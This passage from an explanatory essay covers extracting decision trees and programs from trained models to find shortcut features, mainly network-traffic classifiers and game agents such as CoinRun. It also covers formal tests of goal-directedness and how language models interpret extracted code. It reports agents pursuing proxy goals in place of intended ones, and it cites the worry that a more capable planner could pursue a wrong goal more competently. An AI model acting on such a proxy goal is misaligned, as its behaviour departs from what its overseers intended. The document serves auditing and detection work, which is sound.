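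Jacobs and colleagues traced this to how the data had been recorded. Sessions without a VPN always included an Ethernet header, while about 90 percent of the VPN sessions had none, so byte 49 held different information in the two classes. In most VPN sessions, it gave the protocol as 6 or 17. In the others, it was part of a computer's hardware address and was usually higher than 17.

They then changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to look like those in non-VPN sessions. The tree would misclassify every VPN session, but the network's F1 score did not change, so fidelity on these sessions must have dropped from 100 percent to nearly zero. This is a real example of what Lakkaraju and Bastani proved, that an explanation can imitate a model perfectly while relying on different features.

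The tree still identified roughly the right part of the input, though the three bytes stood in for a larger group of features that coincided with them. Altering bytes 32 to 63 lowered the network's F1 to 0.856. Altering the first 64 bytes lowered it to 0.734, and altering the first 128 lowered it to 0.398. Such large changes also make the input less natural, which may account for part of the drop. But the network clearly depended on something near the start of the data, where most of the content has nothing to do with whether a session uses a VPN.

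In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a short message but claims it is longer, and a vulnerable server fills its reply with private data from memory. The forest was trained to recognise 13 kinds of attack from 78 features. The full tree extracted from it had 899 nodes, so Jacobs and colleagues pruned it to three branches. The first test in the pruned tree picked out every Heartbleed case by the size of the server's largest reply packet.

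When the researchers removed this feature from the data, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. These times were unusually long in the recorded attacks because the attacker had never closed the connection between requests. The researchers then generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after each successful request. The packets were about as large as before, but the times were much shorter, and the forest detected none of the new attacks.

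This result also counts against the first tree. Its main test would have flagged the new attacks, because their largest packets had hardly changed. The forest flagged none of them, so packet size alone was not enough for it, and it probably needed the long times as well. The first tree had hidden the feature that mattered in the new attacks, and the researchers noticed that feature only after removing the one the tree had put first.

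The third model, nPrintML, receives 4,480 features, each representing one bit of a packet header. The tree extracted from it relied heavily on the "time to live" field, a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. Most of the attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64, while one kind came from a Windows computer, which starts it at 128. The counter also differed between harmless traffic and attacks because the harmless traffic came from inside the network and the attacks came from outside.

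Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other prominent features and retrained the model several times. A model retrained on only the bits of one optional header field still reached an F1 of 0.990. This shows that the data offered many proxies, but not which of them the original model used, because each retraining produced a new model.

The tree extracted from Kitsune suggested that the model mainly reacts to the number of packets. As expected, when the researchers spread the attack packets out over time, Kitsune's anomaly score fell, in some cases to the level of normal traffic. But all 115 of Kitsune's features depend on these packet counts, so the intervention changed many of them at once. The result supports the general reading that Kitsune responds to traffic volume, but cannot show that it uses the two counts in the tree.

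Jacobs and colleagues chose models whose code and data were public, and they warn that these cases are not representative of the field. The rate at which they found faults is therefore weak evidence of how common such faults are.

### Whether agreement between trees can break a tie

TRUSTEE's last step chooses the tree with the highest average agreement with the others, which avoids outliers caused by an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the method 50 times on the Heartbleed data without this step, most trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80 percent of cases.

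The method cannot choose between coincident features, because it compares the trees' decisions and not the features they test. Suppose five of the ten trees test `coin_side` and five test `exit_side` at the junction where the coin and the exit are always on the same side. All ten make the same decision in every recorded state, so each has an average agreement of 100 percent, and the scores give no basis for choosing among them.

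Counting how many trees test each feature would at least reveal the tie, as refitting with several random seeds does.

If the data contain a single separating row, TRUSTEE's sampling can miss it, as VIPER's can. A sample of 30 drawn with replacement from 101 rows misses it about 74 percent of the time. Step 4 helps by adding another copy of the row whenever a tree gets it wrong in the checking part. After many rounds, a sample is unlikely to miss the row.

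Jacobs and colleagues argue that finding a shortcut proves that a model has a fault, but finding none does not prove that the model is sound. Likewise, the absence of a proxy from an extracted tree does not rule it out when it coincides with the intended feature, because the two can tie and the tree can leave the proxy out.

The first half holds only once someone has confirmed the shortcut on the model itself. The VPN tree suggested that the network used three particular bytes as a shortcut, but the network did not need them. The evidence for a fault came from altering larger parts of the header. Jacobs and colleagues treat the tree as a guide to what an expert should investigate, and they recommend checking it with modified data.

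### CoinRun itself

None of these programs came from a CoinRun agent. Delfosse and colleagues cite CoinRun as an earlier example of the problem they found in Pong, but they tested SCoBots only on Atari games. In the SCoBots paper, they leave maze games and platform games such as CoinRun to future work, because agents there need information that a list of objects does not include.

Pong was also an easier case for extraction because the ball and the opponent were both on the object list, and their heights often differed by a few pixels in ordinary play. Ordinary CoinRun levels lack even these small differences between the coin and the end wall.

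## From a feature in the code to a goal

Suppose an extracted CoinRun program matches the agent's actions in both ordinary and separating states, and the only object it refers to besides the usual obstacles is the end wall. The agent's actions then depend on where the wall is. The wall may still not be the agent's goal, because a policy can use an object's position in several ways.

### Four uses of the end wall

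Each line in the table could belong to an agent that runs to the end of every training level. The last column describes what happens if the agent can pass through the wall and there is open ground behind it.

| Use of the wall | Line of code | At a permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | `if end_x - agent_x == 1: return "JUMP"` | jumps, then runs on |
| Timing | `if end_x - agent_x == 5: return "JUMP"` | jumps five squares early, then runs on |
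| Steering | `return "RIGHT" if end_x > start_x else "LEFT"` | runs on |
| Target | `return "RIGHT" if end_x > agent_x else "LEFT"` | turns back |

The timing line would help the agent earn reward if the training levels always had a pit just before the wall. An agent with this rule would still jump there if someone filled in the pit. The steering line suits a mixture of ordinary and mirror-image levels, because the agent picks a direction based on which side the wall is on and keeps to it.

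Moving the wall can change the action in all four cases, so all four policies depend on it. Only the target line brings the agent to the wall from both sides. It differs from the steering line by one variable, and the two lines give different actions only when the agent is past the wall. The CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues saw jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall may have been treating the wall as one more obstacle. A program extracted from that agent could mention the wall often even if the wall was not the agent's goal.

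To tell these uses apart, a reader has to look at the actions as well as the tests. In the Seaquest program that Kohler and colleagues published, one branch makes the submarine move down and right while firing, roughly when a shark is below it and to its right, so the submarine approaches the shark. If the leaf returned the opposite direction, the submarine would flee under the same tests. An importance score would be the same in both cases, because it measures how well the tests sort the rows and not what the agent does.

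The same branch also requires `Shark_0.y - Submarine_1.prev_x > 1.24`. This test subtracts one enemy's earlier horizontal position from another's vertical position, so a reader can't infer a goal from it. INTERPRETER gives CART the difference between every pair of features, and CART can use a meaningless difference if it happens to sort the rows well.

A target can also be missing from the code. Kohler and colleagues added the line `if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"` by hand to make the submarine rescue divers. It tests a diver's position but sends the submarine to the surface, which does not appear in the line.

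An agent may pursue even a clear target only as a means to something else. In the maze with keys and chests, an agent that collects keys to open chests and one that collects them regardless would both have "go to the nearest key" in their programs. The two would behave differently once they had spare keys. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent kept collecting keys it didn't need, and that it sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen. In a program for that agent, "key" would have to include pictures of keys it already had.

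### When the program names neither feature

For the flat corridor, the extracted program is a single line:

```
return "RIGHT"
```

All three candidate policies would have produced this line, so it leaves the odds between them where they were.

The coin's absence from the program becomes evidence that the agent ignores the coin when the program still matches the agent in states where a coin-following agent would act differently. Suppose that when the coin is behind it, a coin-following agent moves right anyway in 20 percent of states, because the unusual picture confuses it, while an agent that ignores the coin moves right in 99 percent. If the agent moves right in one of these states, the odds that it ignores the coin rise by a factor of 0.99/0.20, or about 5. An auditor who thought this 50 percent likely should now think it 83 percent likely. Seeing the agent move right in three such states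 would raise the probability to 99 percent if the agent's errors were independent. They may not be, because a coin-following agent that fails to recognise any coin away from a wall would go wrong in all three.

The same rule applies if a size limit removed the program's coin test, or if the program's vocabulary never included the coin. If the agent does follow the coin, the program will fail to match it in those states. With a directly trained tree, such as the one that followed the wall, the lack of a coin test is enough to show that the tree doesn't follow the coin, without checking any further states.

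Langosco and colleagues call "always go right", one of the two policies that ignore the coin, a directional proxy, as opposed to a location proxy such as the corner of a maze. Because a direction is not an object, it will never appear among the features a program tests, only in the actions the program returns.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour with a test adapted from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and two co-authors. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a policy has taken. On one, an agent was pursuing some reward R. On the other, the path came from a device d, a fixed rule with no goal. Each explanation is a weighted average over all the possibilities of its kind:

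p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The weights η are the tester's prior probabilities for each reward and each device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt is larger than p_dev for the paths it takes there. The largest term in the first sum corresponds to the most likely goal, since the probability of R given the path is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

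They tried this in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight. The devices saw only what kind of square lay directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and had a fixed action for each kind. Both explanations allowed for random slips, averaged over every slip rate from 0 to 1. The first two columns of figures give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation:

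| Path | Agents | Devices | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, old place reached | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New start, random moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, new place reached | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row the gap is 15.9 nats, which makes the goal-directed explanation about 8 million times as probable as the other. This is because specifying a goal takes little information. Picking one square out of at most 400 takes no more than ln 400, or about 6 nats, and most of the steps then follow from it. In the third row, describing 50 random steps in four directions takes 50 × ln 4, or about 69 nats, and no choice of goal reduces that.

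Langosco and colleagues generated all these paths from simple rules instead of recording trained networks, so the test has been shown to work on cases built to be clear. A policy like "always go right" is harder to classify. Suppose a corridor has 80 squares, with the end marked at square 40 and open ground beyond it. The agent never slips, and the devices see only whether the next square is free. The agent starts once at square 11 and once at square 60. If it runs to square 80 both times, one of the 80 possible goals explains both paths, so p_agt is 1/80. Half of the devices go right whenever the next square is free, so p_dev is 1/2. The probability of an agent is then about 2 percent. If it stops at square 40 both times, p_agt is again 1/80, but no device fits, because it would have to go right in one run and left in the other while seeing the same free square ahead.

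On these assumptions, the policy that CoinRun agents seem to have learned counts as a device. Its failure, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, would then not meet the formal definition. Other assumptions would reverse this classification. With a richer set of devices and a high weight on short rules, even the second agent could count as a device, because `return "RIGHT" if end_x > agent_x else "LEFT"` is itself a fixed rule. On this test, whether a short if-else program has a goal therefore depends on which rules the tester admits as devices and how much weight the tester gives them.

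### Rules, plans and predictions

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a stricter definition, under which a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that proposes many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead with one learned model, estimates the reward with another, and refines the sequences accordingly. A three-line program that compares `coin_x` with `agent_x` makes no predictions, so it has no goal in this sense, however reliably it finds the coin.

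The oracle network might have a goal even if the program extracted from it does not. In the flat corridor, a planner that aimed for the coin would also move right in every training state, and the extractor would return the same single line. A simple program is therefore no evidence that the network behind it is simple, unless the table includes states where planning would change the action.

There is a case for leaving goals out altogether. A policy is a function from states to actions, so anyone who knows how its actions depend on the features, over the states that matter, can predict everything it will do in those states. Attributing a goal to the agent adds no further predictions about them. Knowing how the actions depend on the features seems to me enough to tell whether a CoinRun agent will run past a displaced coin.

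An auditor needs to know only which way the agent runs when the coin is behind it.

Identifying an agent's goal helps predict what it will do in states that nobody has sampled. Suppose a barrier stands between the agent and a coin to its right, and the only way round starts to the left. An agent that follows the rule "move right if the coin is to the right" gets stuck at the barrier, while an agent that plans a route to the coin goes left first. In an open corridor, both agents could have matched the same program in every state. Knowing the planner's goal would let someone predict the detour, which they would get wrong if they knew only that its actions depended on the coin.

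Ngo and colleagues add a reason that concerns later training. If a planner's model of the world improves while its estimate of reward stays biased, it will pursue the wrong goal more competently. We could not predict that change from a list of the features its present actions depend on. Goals therefore predict more than rules do for agents that find new routes to the same place, and we can test for this directly by placing a barrier with a detour in the agent's path. If the agent jumps endlessly at a wall with the coin behind it, a rule predicts its behavior just as well.

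### What people get from reading a policy

All of this assumes that the reader understands the program. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare INTERPRETER's Pong policy with policies from three other methods, one of them written as long polynomial equations. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could see how much each feature mattered, whether they could follow how the policy used it, whether they trusted the policy to choose the right action for the right reasons, and how easily they could correct the policy. INTERPRETER's policy got the highest ratings.

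The study recorded opinions and did not test whether anyone could find a proxy. INTERPRETER's published Pong program includes a condition on the opponent's paddle, but the questionnaire did not ask what would happen if the opponent stood still. The instructions told participants, "You do not have to carefully read them". In their later study of 40,000 policies, Kohler and colleagues measured readability without human readers, using stand-ins for how easily a person could work out a policy's actions. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, note that researchers have studied how to learn game strategies much more than whether players understand the learned strategies.

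A better test is to train agents on different rewards in the same game and ask people which goal an agent has, as *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 100 people and four Ms. Pacman agents. One agent ate dots, one hunted ghosts, one survived as long as possible and one tried to lose a life quickly. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. People were right 53.0 percent of the time when they saw a video of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9 percent with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7 percent with a description of its next action, and 22.5 percent with a saliency map. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

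People's confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. Among answers based on the next action, those marked "very confident" were right only 20.8 percent of the time. Ratings of how well people understood an explanation did not track their accuracy either, which is a reason to discount the ratings in the INTERPRETER study.

Towers and colleagues did not test programs or trees. Readers might do better with a program, because it gives the action for every state and not just the next one. But the participants chose from a list of four goals, which an auditor looking for an unknown proxy would not have.

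### Language models as readers

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) come closer to the case of an extracted tree in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They used DAgger to fit trees to agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task, then gave GPT-4 the path of tests that led to a particular action. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the right answer was known. A "rescue" agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, while a "search" agent explored every room first.

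In the revealing states, both strategies called for the same action. GPT-4 named the search agent's strategy correctly in 90 percent of 20 such states when it had the path from the tree. It was never right when it had examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no information about the behaviour, because it assumed that the agent was rescuing. The tree corrected this assumption, but even with the path, GPT-4 identified the specific goal of the move in only 35 percent of these states.

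Zhang and colleagues also tested 29 people. Their odds of correctly predicting the agent's next action were about 18 times as high with GPT-4's explanation as with the path itself in plain text, so the bare rules were hard to use. But the participants could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations. Some preferred an explanation they knew did not match the agent's strategy, because they thought it could be true of some other agent.

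A language model asked to explain a program may describe what it learned about the game in training instead of the code it is given. Kohler and colleagues raise this worry about earlier work that used language models to explain Atari policies. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) offers a partial check. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in ordinary language, a second checks the explanation for programming jargon, and a third tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score is how closely the rebuilt program agrees with the original in the best of five attempts.

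For 20 programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game, versions rebuilt from explanations chose the same action as the originals in 94 percent of states, compared with 73 percent for a different program picked at random from the same set. When Bashir and colleagues padded the originals with 23 lines that didn't affect their behavior, agreement fell to 73 percent, so the rebuilt programs matched the originals no better than a random pick did.

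As a test of how much of the rebuilt programs' agreement with the originals came from prior knowledge, GPT-4 also wrote programs to play the game well without being given any explanation. These programs had the same results as the originals against 42 percent of opponents, compared with 84 percent for the rebuilt ones. The explanations therefore carried information about the particular program. But all the originals came from a search for winning strategies, as a model that knows the game would predict. The test did not include a program with an unexpected aim, for which prior knowledge and the code would suggest different goals.

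In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) created that conflict in ordinary software by replacing descriptive names in the code with neutral ones, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. GPT-4o's score for summarising the purpose of code fell from 87.3 to 58.7. It recognised a Minesweeper game with the original names, but without them it could only describe the code line by line. On short competition problems, where names carry little meaning, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

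Misleading names remove information and can also suggest a wrong reading of the code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave programs names taken from unrelated code, and the models' answers often moved towards what the names suggested. They tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 also kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code.

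Extracted programs are especially vulnerable to misleading feature names, because only the name links a number to an object in the game. If a faulty detector reports the wall's position as `coin_x`, nothing in the program reveals the error, and a person would be misled as easily as a model.

An auditor can at least keep names from influencing how the reader interprets the program by using labels such as `f1` and `f2` and not mentioning the game. The auditor also gives the reader some separating states as numbers, asks the reader to predict the action in each, and runs the program to check. To test the readers, researchers could give them programs from agents with a known proxy and from agents without one, and ask where each agent will go when the coin moves. If 40 readers each guessed between two possible answers, 26 or more would be correct only about 4 percent of the time.
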